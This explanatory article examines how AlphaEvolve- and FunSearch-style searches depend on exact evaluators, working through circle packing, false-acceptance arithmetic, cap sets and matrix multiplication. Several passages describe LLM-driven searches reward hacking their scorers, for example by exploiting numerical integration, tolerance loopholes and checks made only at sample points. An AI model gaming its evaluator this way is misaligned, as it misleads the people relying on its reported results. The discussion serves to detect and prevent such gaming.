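# Why automated algorithm discovery depends on cheap, exact evaluators

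## Search guided by an automatic evaluator

Automated algorithm discovery is the use of software to find new algorithms, or new mathematical objects such as dense packings, without a person working out each step. The best-known recent systems are FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), both from Google DeepMind. In each, a large language model writes many variants of a computer program, ordinary code runs and scores every variant, and those with good scores become starting points for more variants. According to the white paper *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the system's main limitation is that it handles only problems for which somebody can devise an automated evaluator.

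A *candidate* is any program, construction or proof scored during a search. The *generator*, usually a language model, proposes candidates, and the *evaluator* checks and scores them without human help. *Evaluator-guided search* repeats these two steps in a loop. The *true objective* is what the people running the search want, and the score is only a proxy for it. For example, when Google used AlphaEvolve on job scheduling in its data centres, the true objective was to waste less capacity on future workloads, while the evaluator was a simulator that replayed past ones.

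### A small example

Developers of these systems often test them on the problem of placing 26 circles of any sizes inside a unit square so that no two overlap and the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A candidate is a program that outputs 26 rows, each giving the x and y coordinates of a circle's centre and its radius r.

The evaluator needs only school geometry. Sander (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, sets out the conditions. Every radius must be positive, and every circle must lie inside the square:

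r ≤ x ≤ 1 − r and r ≤ y ≤ 1 − r

For every pair of circles, the centres must be at least as far apart as the two radii added together:

(x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)² ≥ (r₁ + r₂)²

With 26 circles there are 325 pairs, so the whole check takes a small fraction of a second. If any condition fails, the evaluator returns a score of zero. Otherwise it returns the sum of the radii.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose the archive, the database of programs scored so far, holds a crude program that divides the square into a six-by-six grid and puts a circle in 26 of the 36 cells. Each radius is 1/12, so the score is 26/12, or about 2.167.

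AlphaEvolve starts each turn by drawing a parent program from its archive, along with a few others that serve as inspiration. It doesn't always take the top scorer, since a search that builds only on its current best can get stuck on variations of one idea. The archive uses ideas from two older techniques: MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program of each of many types, and island models, in which separate populations develop side by side. Leleu, Gunathilaka and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery*, tried simpler rules that take the best program, or one of the best five, 85 percent of the time and a random one otherwise. They got higher scores on circle packing and similar problems with a rule that learns which ideas go with good and bad programs, and they attribute most of the gain to learning which ideas to avoid.

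Next the system assembles a prompt containing the code and scores of the parent and the other programs, a description of the problem, and instructions on the form of the answer. Users can also add advice. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) reproduces a prompt for the 26-circle problem from OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart of AlphaEvolve. The prompt includes the hints that AlphaEvolve reached a sum of 2.635, that hexagonal patterns are common where circles are densest, and that the edges of a square make packing harder. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* and found that insightful expert advice almost always led to significantly better results.

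The language model returns an edit to the parent program. In AlphaEvolve, this is normally a set of paired code blocks, each containing the code to find and its replacement. *Helix* (2026) uses the same format for the circle task. For short programs, the model can rewrite the whole program instead. Edits apply only to sections the user has marked as editable, so the scoring code stays as the user wrote it. In the example, the model replaces the grid with a five-by-five one of 25 circles, each with radius 0.1, and places the last circle, with radius 0.05, in the gap between four of them.

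The system now runs the edited program and passes the output to the evaluator. The radii add up to 2.55, far better than the parent's 2.167. But the last circle's centre is only about 0.141 from the centres of the four surrounding circles, and its radius plus that of any one of them is 0.15. The circles overlap, so the score is zero. On a later turn, the model reduces the last circle's radius to 0.04. The two radii now add up to 0.14, every condition holds, and the program scores 2.54.

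Finally, the program and its score go into the archive, and later turns can draw the program as a parent. AlphaEvolve runs many of these turns at once, so a slow evaluation doesn't hold up the others. Users can also order tests by difficulty, so a program reaches the harder tests only after doing well on the easier ones.

Above a sum of 2.54, improvements on this problem are small. AlphaEvolve raised the best known sum from 2.6340 to 2.6358, a gain of about 0.00007 per circle. An evaluator that allowed an error of 0.0001 in each radius would have accepted the old packing, with every circle drawn slightly too large, as a new record. Sander's checker therefore allows no tolerance and shares no code with the programs it checks.

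The five-by-five program writes down a packing directly, but AlphaEvolve's stronger results in mathematics mostly came from programs that search for a construction. Each program starts from the best construction found so far and runs for a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds. Its score is the score of the best construction it finds. Georgiev and colleagues explain that a call to a language model is far more expensive than scoring one packing, so it is more efficient to have each call produce a program that tries millions of packings.

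They also give a reason to search among programs when the goal is a single object. Many of the best objects in mathematics can be described by short programs, while the many mediocre ones where an ordinary search gets stuck often can't. When the best object is highly symmetric, this favours programs that build it directly. Novikov and colleagues expect programs that search for the object to do better when it is irregular.

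### What the evaluator receives

In the circle problem, the evaluator receives only 78 numbers. It has no information about how the program produced them, whether a person could follow the method, or whether the packing had already been published. *EvoDuet* (2026) describes a system that searches the web as well as writing programs. One of its queries was for the coordinates of a published packing with a sum near 2.635977, for the next program to use directly. A program that pasted in those coordinates would get an excellent score. It would deserve that score if the goal were a good packing, but it would have achieved nothing if the goal were a new discovery. The evaluator can't separate these cases because the 78 numbers are the same whether the packing was copied or discovered.

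A program that scores well at placing 26 circles may not be able to place 27. When Georgiev and colleagues wanted a construction that works at every size, they changed the evaluator to score each program on the constructions it produced for many sizes. Leleu and colleagues define the goal of the search as finding the program x that maximizes E(x; C), where E is the evaluator and C is the task. This formula has no separate term for the true objective, so anything the evaluator leaves out affects the search only through hints in the prompt and the model's own tendencies.

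A score also doesn't show which part of a system produced the result. Sander ran a minimal version of the loop on a home computer, for $27.72 in model fees, and reports new records for ten circle-packing problems with between 101 and 114 circles, all of which the record-keeping site Packomania accepted. According to the log, however, the starting program had already beaten all ten records before the language model proposed anything. The final sums exceed the old records by a total of 2.6, and about 2.0 of that came from the starting program, going by the totals in the log. The packings are valid, and anyone can check them, but the records are much weaker evidence of the language model's contribution than the paper's title suggests.

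### Why wrong proposals do little harm

Language models can be useful in mathematical research despite their confident mistakes when an evaluator tests every proposal before anything builds on it. The proposal with the overlapping circle at radius 0.05 wasted only one model call and one quick check, and the search still had the program with the six-by-six grid.

A chain of 100 unchecked steps, each correct 95 percent of the time, is entirely correct only about 0.6 percent of the time. With a reliable check after each step, even a generator that is right 5 percent of the time can make progress, averaging 20 attempts per step. Novikov and colleagues similarly argue that because code does the scoring in AlphaEvolve, the process can continue for many steps without the model's false claims accumulating.

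Sander's log records 14 proposals, of which the loop kept eight and rejected five that brought no improvement, while one contained no code. The five rejected proposals used up $11.41, or 41 percent of the budget, but did no other damage. Some bad ideas can even be useful. Georgiev and colleagues found that runs using only the most capable models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in cheaper ones. They suggest that the weaker models add variety, though their ideas are generally poorer.

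This search depends on the evaluator rejecting faulty candidates. A *false acceptance* occurs when the evaluator gives a good score to a candidate that fails the true objective. The faulty program then enters the archive, later prompts present it to the model as a success, and its descendants inherit the fault. Georgiev and colleagues also observed false acceptances, in runs where the system found loopholes in the scoring instead of genuine solutions.

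### Asking a model, searching with it and training it

Evaluator-guided search keeps an archive of earlier successes that new attempts can build on. Without the archive, one could still ask a language model a thousand times for a packing of 26 circles and have an evaluator pick the best answer. That is better than asking once, but the thousandth attempt gains nothing from the 999 before it. Novikov and colleagues measured the archive's effect by removing it and giving the model the same initial program every time. With the same amount of computing, results were clearly worse on the two problems they tested, faster matrix multiplication and the packing of spheres around a central sphere. They averaged over only three runs per setting, but the gap was large enough to show.

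AlphaEvolve's loop never changes the language model. The search's results are stored only in the archive, as programs that people can read. Reinforcement learning instead uses scores to adjust the model's internal parameters so that it becomes more likely to produce high-scoring output. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) combines the two methods, training the model during a similar search on the same circle problem. If the evaluator has a flaw, a person running a pure search can find the faulty program in the archive and remove it along with its descendants. After training, part of the flaw's effect is in the model's parameters, where it is much harder to locate.

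### From genetic programming to a cloud service

The loop is older than language models. In genetic programming, which has a literature going back to the early 1990s, a computer keeps a population of programs, changes them at random, recombines pieces of them and retains the fittest. Its weak point was that researchers had to write the rules for altering programs by hand, and such rules are hard to design and may miss what matters in a given field. A language model trained on large amounts of code removes the need for handwritten rules, because it can propose changes that a programmer might make.

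Google DeepMind announced FunSearch on December 14, 2023. The name refers to searching for functions in computer code, and Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023), in *FunSearch*, claimed for it the first discoveries in open problems in the mathematical sciences made with large language models. The scientific account is Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, which appeared in the journal *Nature*. AlphaEvolve followed on May 14, 2025. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the announcement, presents the step between them as one from single functions to entire codebases. The white paper lists further differences:

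| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What it edits | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Time for one evaluation | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel, on specialized chips |
| Language model | Small; larger ones brought no benefit | Frontier models; better ones give better results |
| Content of the prompt | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, instructions, literature, evaluation results |
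| Scores | One | Several at once |

AlphaEvolve also needed far fewer model samples. The 2025 version combined two Google models. The faster Gemini 2.0 Flash generated many ideas, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally supplied better ones.

Google did not release AlphaEvolve's code, and others soon built their own versions. Georgiev and colleagues name OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. Another, *CodeEvolve* (2025), gives its language model AlphaEvolve's circle-packing sum, to 16 decimal places, as the target to beat. Google opened a private preview of AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*) and made it available to all Google Cloud customers on July 9, 2026 (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*).

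*Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) describes how the service splits the loop between Google and the customer. Google supplies the generator and the search machinery, while the customer supplies a starting program and a deterministic evaluator. Google sends candidates to the customer's own computers, where the evaluator scores them, and only the scores go back.

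## Exactness, cost, noise and gameability

AlphaEvolve customers can use almost anything as an evaluator, from an algebraic identity to a load test on live machines. How well the search works depends mostly on the evaluator's exactness, cost, noise and gameability.

An evaluator is *exact* if it gives the right verdict on every possible candidate under a stated criterion. The circle-packing check is exact as long as rounding errors can't change the verdict. A test suite for a sorting program usually isn't exact, because a program can pass every test and still fail on some other list.

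*Cost* is the time or money that one evaluation takes. It determines the evaluation budget, meaning the number of evaluations a search can afford.

*Noise* is random variation in the score when the same candidate runs again. *ExpEvolve* (2026) treats a noise-free evaluator as a function with a single score for each program. A noisy evaluator commonly returns

score = F(x) + ε

where F(x) is the average score of candidate x and ε is a random error that changes from run to run.

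*Gameability* is how easily a search can raise the score through a flaw in the evaluator instead of meeting the true objective. Researchers call this behavior evaluator exploitation or reward hacking.

Noise and gameability both produce wrong scores, but repeating the evaluation reduces only the error from noise. Averaging 100 independent runs cuts the typical random error to a tenth, but a candidate that uses a loophole can get the same inflated score in every run.

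### Telling the properties apart

An evaluator can be exact but slow. *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (2025) describes a search for gadgets, small structures that mathematicians use to prove that some problems are hard even to solve approximately. Scoring a gadget means solving an optimization problem, and the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of variables. The researchers used AlphaEvolve to write a scorer that was 10,000 times as fast at some sizes. Their biggest challenge was to stop AlphaEvolve from producing a scorer that was much faster but wrong.

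Other evaluators are quick but noisy. In *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature*, Li (2026) had a language model write programs for packing items into as few containers as possible and for finding short routes. The evaluator scored each program on a small random batch of test cases instead of the full set. Larger batches, which give less noisy scores, led to better programs after 150 steps in six of seven settings. Li also found that archived scores tend to be too high, since a search keeps some programs only because they got lucky with their batch.

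An evaluator with no noise can still be gamed. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) reports a search for a function that measures progress in simplifying singularities, the points where a geometric shape isn't smooth. Mathematicians simplify them with a series of operations called blow-ups, and a useful function must go down as the series proceeds. Some early candidates relied on the number of components created so far by the blow-ups. That number keeps growing whatever happens to the singularity, so a function built on it can fall steadily even if the singularity gets no simpler. The evaluator was deterministic and would have given these candidates the same good score on every run.

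### Graded and pass-or-fail scores

Evaluators also differ in how finely they distinguish between failed attempts. The circle-packing evaluator gives zero to any packing with an overlap, so an almost valid packing scores no better than one in which all 26 circles are piled together. A graded score would rank the first higher. Georgiev and colleagues found that continuous scores guided the search better than discrete ones on some of their problems.

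In matrix multiplication, the natural score is the number of multiplications a scheme needs, but this is a whole number that rarely changes. Novikov and colleagues therefore ran each program from several random starting points and also scored it on the fraction of runs that reached its lowest count. A program that reaches 49 multiplications in half its runs then ranks above one that reaches 49 in a tenth of its runs, so the search can make progress before any program reaches 48.

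Some problems have no natural measure of partial progress. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) includes one such problem, the search for Hadamard matrices of sizes where nobody has found one. These are square grids of 1s and −1s in which every two rows are perpendicular. An evaluator could score a grid by counting its perpendicular pairs of rows, but a grid in which nearly all pairs are perpendicular may still be far from a solution.

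Google's documentation gives conflicting advice on how to score incorrect candidates. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* recommends a failure score for every incorrect candidate, however fast or cheap it is, as the main defence against gaming. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends penalties that grow with the size of the violation, even for hard constraints, because they give the search more information.

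In the 26-circle problem, the invalid packing with a sum of 2.55 had four overlaps of about 0.0086 each, or 0.034 in total. Suppose the score is the sum of the radii minus w times the total overlap. With w = 1, the invalid packing scores about 2.516, which is below the valid packing at 2.54 but well above the six-by-six grid at 2.167. This ranking steers the search toward the five-by-five layout. With w = 0.1, the invalid packing scores about 2.547 and beats the valid one. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns of this outcome and suggests a much larger penalty. It is safer to guide the search with the graded score and apply the strict check before reporting a result.

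### Why a small error rate matters so much

Let p be the share of good candidates among those the generator proposes, and let f be the share of bad candidates that the evaluator wrongly accepts. Assume that it accepts every good one. Out of N candidates, it accepts on average pN good ones and f(1 − p)N bad ones, so the share of good candidates among those accepted is

p / (p + f(1 − p))

Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is good, and the evaluator accepts every good candidate and one in 1,000 bad ones. Out of ten million candidates, it accepts all 1,000 good ones and about 9,999 of the 9,999,000 bad ones. Only about 9 percent of the accepted candidates are good, although the evaluator is right 99.9 percent of the time.

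When f = 0, the share is 100 percent for any p above zero. A weak generator then only needs more samples, 1/p on average, or 10,000 in this example. Even a 90 percent share with the same generator would require f to fall to about 1 in 90,000.

Extra samples can't make up for false acceptances. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, considers a system that draws N candidates and submits one of the accepted ones at random. If s = p + f(1 − p) is the chance that the evaluator accepts any one candidate, the chance of submitting a good one is

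(p / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, which leaves p/s, the same share as before. For p = 1/10,000 the formula gives these chances of success:

| Candidates tried | f = 0 | f = 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 6.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 9.1% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 9.1% |

At 100 candidates, the flawed evaluator does almost as well as the exact one. At 100,000, success is nearly certain with the exact evaluator, but the chance of success with the flawed one levels off at 9 percent. An error rate that has little effect in a short trial can therefore make a long search fail. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had already argued in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that false acceptances by unit tests limit the accuracy of repeated sampling, however many samples are drawn. They also found that when wrong answers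 carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

Iyengar gives an example of a weak evaluator, a majority vote among a model's own answers to mathematics problems. With enough attempts, the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 98 percent of the problems correctly at least once, but the vote picked a correct answer for only about 43 percent.

Wrongly rejecting good candidates is far less serious than accepting bad ones. If the evaluator rejects half of the good candidates and f is zero, the search needs twice as many samples, but everything it accepts is still good. The system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) relies on this asymmetry. It uses language models to judge olympiad proofs, and a correct proof that they reject usually stays in the pool for further work. Relaxing the acceptance rule to 14 favourable judgments out of 16 raised the rate of false acceptances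 from about 1 percent to 17 percent.

Whether accepting 1 percent of wrong proofs is good enough depends on how often the generator is right. If half of its proofs are right, 99 percent of the accepted ones are right too, but if only one in 10,000 is right, 99 percent of the accepted ones are wrong.

An imperfect evaluator can still be very useful as a filter. In the example with p = 1/10,000 and f = 1/1,000, an accepted candidate is about 900 times as likely to be good as one picked at random. Someone with a slow but exact check would need to examine only about 11 accepted candidates, on average, to find a good one. False acceptances cause trouble when nobody runs the exact check, or when the search has already built hundreds of programs on a faulty program.

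### How search makes the error rate worse

The formula treats p and f as fixed, but both can move in the wrong direction during a search.

Good new candidates become rarer as a search uses up the easy ones. If the error rate stays constant, the system eventually adds false discoveries faster than genuine ones, which *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) calls a contamination trap. If the fraction of good candidates, p, falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million while the false-pass rate, f, stays at 1 in 1,000, the share of passed candidates that are good drops from 9 percent to 0.1 percent. A success that comes only after many attempts is therefore more suspect. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts rechecked solutions that an automatic checker had passed, and the share of false passes was higher on problems that had needed more attempts.

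Meanwhile, f can rise because the search selects whatever scores well, including mistakes. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) demonstrates this with a tiny programming task and a learned evaluator that rates programs by their instructions without running them. On the paper's measure of soundness, an evaluator that runs the programs scores 1.00 for any number of samples, while the learned one falls from 1.00 with one sample to 0.64 with 16 and 0.13 with 2,048. The learned evaluator is deliberately shallow, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism but don't predict how fast a better evaluator would fail.

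The loopholes that Georgiev and colleagues met included checks that tested a condition only at selected points. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

0.01 − sin²(10πx)

equals 0.01 at all eleven points and drops to −0.99 between them. A random function would hardly ever have this shape, so an error rate measured on random functions might look excellent. A search that gains from such a function has a reason to find it.

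### Ten research problems compared

In *Janus*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected figures on how long one validation takes in several fields, as part of their argument for using fast predictions to decide which candidates get a slow test. The last column below shows how long it would take to run 10,000 validations one after another, the average number needed to find a good candidate when one in 10,000 is good.

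| Problem | One validation | Time | 10,000 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying 4×4 matrices | Check a scheme with 48 multiplications | 0.7 milliseconds | 7 seconds |
| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions | Check all distances among 593 points | 0.62 seconds | 1.7 hours |
| Light-trapping cavity | One 3D physics simulation | 10 hours | 11 years |
| Network congestion control | Simulate 5 seconds of traffic among 6,144 computers | 11–27 hours | 13–31 years |
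| Fast battery charging | Charge and discharge a real cell 100 times | 4 days | 110 years |

The contrast is a little too strong, because the two mathematical times are for checking a finished result. During the search, AlphaEvolve often let a program run for many minutes before checking what it had found. Novikov and colleagues say that about 100 hours of computing per candidate is feasible, since AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of candidates and can spread the work over many machines. A 27-hour network simulation is within that limit. Battery tests are harder to speed up this way, because each parallel test needs another cell and charging station.

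The table below rates ten problems on all four properties. The times were measured, but the other ratings are rough judgements about typical evaluators, and a careful team could improve several of these evaluators.

| Problem | Exact? | Cost of one evaluation | Noise | Gameability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication schemes | Yes | Under 1 millisecond for a finished scheme | None | Very low |
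| Gadgets for hardness proofs | Yes | Exponential in size | None | Very low with a correct scorer |
| Closed formulas for numerical constants | Nearly: 20 digits must match | Low | None | Moderate |
| Speed of chip-level programs (kernels) | No: tests cover only some inputs | Low | Moderate | High |
| Data-centre scheduling | No: past workloads stand in for future ones | Moderate | None with a fixed replay | Moderate |
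| Training recipes for language models | No: a small test stands in for later use | Hours to weeks | Moderate | Moderate |
| Network congestion control | No: a simulator stands in for the network | 11–27 hours | Low to moderate | Moderate |
| Fast battery charging | No: 100 cycles stand in for a full life | 4 days | Moderate | Low |
| Wet-lab biology | No: a lab test stands in for the effect in patients | Days to months | High | Moderate |
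| Choice of research questions | No agreed criterion | Years | High | High |

Kernels get a poor rating, although evaluating them takes little compute, because the evaluator must both measure speed and confirm that the answers are still right. Running times vary between measurements, so a search that keeps the fastest result will tend to keep lucky measurements. When AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel for attention, a central calculation in language models, the search used an inexact evaluator that compared outputs on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every input.

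Novikov and colleagues place tasks that require manual experiments outside AlphaEvolve's scope, and note that researchers can simulate or automate only some experiments in the natural sciences. AlphaEvolve can also use scores from a language model, for example for a program's simplicity, but the developers hadn't optimized the system for this.

This limit concerns automation, so it doesn't correspond exactly to the table. A laboratory where robots run every test would meet the condition even if each result took a week and varied widely. Google Cloud's *Use case qualification criteria* are stricter, calling fast, automated and deterministic evaluation critical. They don't require exactness, though. Estimates from test data and simulators qualify, as do load tests on real infrastructure, whose results are rarely deterministic.

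### Borderline cases

An exact evaluator can check the wrong criterion. The count of 48 multiplications for 4×4 matrices is correct, but the scheme uses complex numbers, and multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three ordinary multiplications. For matrices of ordinary numbers, it may therefore need up to 144 multiplications, where the older method needs 49. The evaluator is exact for the question of how few complex multiplications are enough, but it would be a poor choice for somebody who wanted faster code for ordinary matrices. Exactness therefore has to refer to a stated criterion, which is why *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) leaves the mathematician to design scores that reflect the intended mathematics.

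Closed formulas are a less clear case. Wang and colleagues ask models for a formula that equals a given number, such as the value of a difficult integral, and accept it if it matches up to 20 digits. They acknowledge that a match isn't a proof. But a wrong formula of about the right size would match 20 digits by chance only about once in 10²⁰ attempts, so f is negligible for accidental matches. The prompt shows at most five significant digits, so a model can't fit a formula to the full value.

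The main weakness of the numerical comparison is that the original integral also matches every digit, so a system could pass by returning the problem unsolved. Wang and colleagues forbid unevaluated integrals and similar evasions, and use a language model to screen for them. The numerical comparison is almost exact, but the complete evaluator is only as reliable as that screening.

Fixing the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, can reduce noise but make an evaluator easier to game. Every candidate faces the same simulated traffic or test cases, so scores stop varying between runs, but a candidate can score well by suiting those particular cases. The same problem arises with training recipes. *Evolving LLM fine-tuning hyperparameters with AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* scores each recipe on examples that the trained model has never seen, but the search repeatedly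 uses those examples to choose between recipes. Google Cloud's guidance on reward hacking recommends fixed seeds and, because of this problem, also recommends testing the winning programs on data that the search never used.

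## Constructions that can be checked exactly

An extremal problem in mathematics is to find how large or small something can be, such as the largest number of points one can choose from a grid with no three on a line. These problems suit evaluator-guided search because a single object proves a bound. If someone finds 20 points that meet the condition, the maximum is at least 20, regardless of how they found them. Such an object is a *certificate*, meaning that anyone can use it to check the claim without repeating the search.

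### Cap sets

FunSearch's best-known result was a cap set, which is a set of points in the grid F₃ⁿ with no three on a line. The grid has n dimensions and 3ⁿ points, and each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. Three distinct points lie on a line if they add up to zero modulo 3, meaning that the sum in each coordinate is a multiple of 3.

For any two points a and b, exactly one point completes the line, namely −(a + b). The evaluator can therefore go through the pairs, compute the third point for each and look it up in the set. The set (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) in two dimensions has six pairs:

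| Pair | Point that completes the line |
|---|---|
| (0,0) and (0,1) | (0,2) |
| (0,0) and (1,0) | (2,0) |
| (0,0) and (1,1) | (2,2) |
| (0,1) and (1,0) | (2,2) |
| (0,1) and (1,1) | (2,1) |
| (1,0) and (1,1) | (1,2) |

None of the points on the right belongs to the set, so the four points form a cap set.

In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points. The largest known cap set had 496 of them until Romera-Paredes and colleagues reported one with 512, which FunSearch had found. Checking it takes one look-up for each of its 130,816 pairs of points, which a laptop finishes in well under a second. Every number involved is a small integer, so rounding can't affect the result.

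### Multiplying 4×4 matrices

The schoolbook way to multiply two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method for 2×2 matrices, applied recursively, takes 49. AlphaEvolve's scheme for complex-valued matrices takes 48.

The algorithm multiplies two 4×4 matrices, A and B, in 48 steps. Each step multiplies a weighted sum of A's entries by a weighted sum of B's entries, then adds the result, again with weights, to the entries of the product C. Each matrix has 16 entries, so three lists of 16 weights describe step r: uᵣ for A, vᵣ for B and wᵣ for C.

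Let T(i, j, k) be 1 if the correct formula for the kth entry of C contains the ith entry of A times the jth entry of B, and 0 if it doesn't. The scheme is correct if

u₁(i)v₁(j)w₁(k) + u₂(i)v₂(j)w₂(k) + … + u₄₈(i)v₄₈(j)w₄₈(k) = T(i, j, k)

for every i, j and k from 1 to 16. That makes 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 equations, of which 64 have a 1 on the right and 4,032 have a 0. The evaluator adds up 48 terms for each equation, or about 197,000 in all.

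Strassen's 2×2 method shows what the equations test. The top right entry of the answer should be a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, and the method computes it as

a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) + (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂

The unwanted product a₁₁b₂₂ appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so its total is 0. The two wanted products each have a total of 1.

A scheme that satisfies all 4,096 equations works for all of the infinitely many pairs of 4×4 matrices. The real and imaginary parts of the weights in AlphaEvolve's scheme are multiples of one half, which a computer stores exactly. Weights such as 0.4999997 would satisfy the equations only approximately, and an evaluator that accepted them could certify a false record. For some tables like T, which mathematicians call tensors, a scheme with too few steps can get arbitrarily close to the right values without ever reaching them.

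### A study of 67 problems

Georgiev and colleagues ran the largest published test of this kind of search, using 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Some of the problems were solved and some were open, and most required bounds on a numerical quantity. Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average. The team wrote up every problem it tried, including those it attempted only briefly.

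According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, AlphaEvolve made small improvements on the best known solutions to 23 problems and equalled them on 36. That leaves eight on which it fell short. The results below give an idea of the margins:

| Quantity | Best before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 592 | 593 |
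| Constant in the arithmetic Kakeya problem, for one set of slopes (higher) | 1.61226 | 1.668 |
| Difference-basis constant (lower) | 2.6571 | 2.6390 |
| Constant in Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 |
| Energy of 306 electrons on a sphere (lower) | 43,862.56978 | 43,862.56978 |
| Smallest distance among 200 points on a sphere (higher) | 0.26099 | 0.26082 |

Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the four mathematicians, told Quanta Magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. The team needed a day or two for each, often outside its own fields. The study is good evidence that one system can do competent work on many problems quickly, but weaker evidence about mathematics in general, because the team mostly chose problems it could restate as optimizing a score.

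AlphaEvolve did less well in an experiment in analytic number theory, which uses calculus to study whole numbers. The prime number theorem says that the number of primes up to x, divided by x/log x, approaches 1 as x grows. In the nineteenth century, Pafnuty Chebyshev proved weaker bounds on this ratio by choosing a finite list of weights ν(n) for which the sum of ν(n)/n is zero. Suppose that the sum of ν(n)⌊x/n⌋ is at most λ for every x, where ⌊x/n⌋ is x/n rounded down. Then the limit of the ratio is at least A/λ, where A is minus the sum of ν(n) log(n)/n.

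If the numbers 1 and 30 have weight 1, and 2, 3 and 5 have weight −1, the rounded sum repeats every 30 steps. Checking x from 1 to 30 is therefore enough to show that the sum is always 0 or 1. This proves a lower bound of about 0.921.

AlphaEvolve reached 0.938, while J. J. Sylvester's nineteenth-century bound is 0.9926. But Georgiev and colleagues had deliberately withheld the problem from the system, telling it only that the hidden score had something to do with number theory, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would do with the full problem. Its programs still arrived at truncated versions of the Möbius function, the standard ingredient of good weights.

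In another number theory problem, the search looked for large sets of whole numbers in which no two differ by a perfect square or, in a second version, a perfect cube. It quickly reproduced the known bounds for both but didn't improve either.

### Scores for near misses

One of the 67 problems concerns cylinders that all touch one another. Two cylinders of radius 1 touch when their axes are exactly 2 apart, and a small change to an arrangement almost never produces exactly 2. If an evaluator simply counted the touching cylinders and rejected any arrangement with an overlap, nearly all progress would leave the score unchanged, as with other pass-or-fail scores.

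Georgiev and colleagues instead used a continuous score that depended on the distances, and the search became faster and more successful. Suppose the penalty for each pair of cylinders is (d − 2)², where d is the distance between their axes. Reducing d from 2.3 to 2.1 cuts the penalty from 0.09 to 0.01. Even a tiny penalty doesn't prove that an arrangement with exact contact exists.

For some problems, a better description of the candidate removes the near misses. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* gives the example of packing equal circles in a square. A candidate lists only the centres, and the evaluator computes the largest radius that fits. This radius is the smaller of the shortest distance from a centre to a wall and half the shortest distance between two centres. Any list of distinct centres inside the square then gives a valid packing, with the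 radius as a graded score.

### Where exactness slips

Many problems are stated exactly but involve distances, areas or continuous motion, which computers usually handle approximately. Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. To find a counterexample, the team looked for a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it. The team's first evaluator accepted distances that agreed to high precision, and the search placed many of the points in almost the same spot.

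Eight points on a circle, in two groups of four that are each 10⁻¹² wide, form a convex polygon. From any vertex, the distances to the four points in the other group differ by at most 10⁻¹². An evaluator with a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰ would wrongly accept this polygon as a counterexample in which every vertex has four others at equal distance. No vertex has even three others at equal distance, because a circle centered on a vertex crosses the original circle in at most two places.

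Numerical integration caused similar trouble in the first problem Georgiev and colleagues attempted. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. They report that the search always ended with highly irregular functions that exploited the integration method and got impossibly high scores. They would now allow only step functions with fixed-width steps, which had worked well on related problems.

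One of those problems shows the advantage of using step functions. It concerns functions f that are never negative and are zero outside the interval from −1/4 to 1/4. The autocorrelation of f at t is the integral of f(x)f(t − x) over all x. The goal is to find the largest constant C such that, for every such f, the peak of the autocorrelation is at least C times the square of the area under f. Any single f therefore gives an upper bound on C.

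If f has n steps of equal width with heights h₁ to hₙ, its autocorrelation consists of straight lines between evenly spaced points. The peak must be at one of those points, so the evaluator needs no numerical integration:

C ≤ 2n × (largest sum of hᵢhⱼ with i + j fixed) / (h₁ + … + hₙ)²

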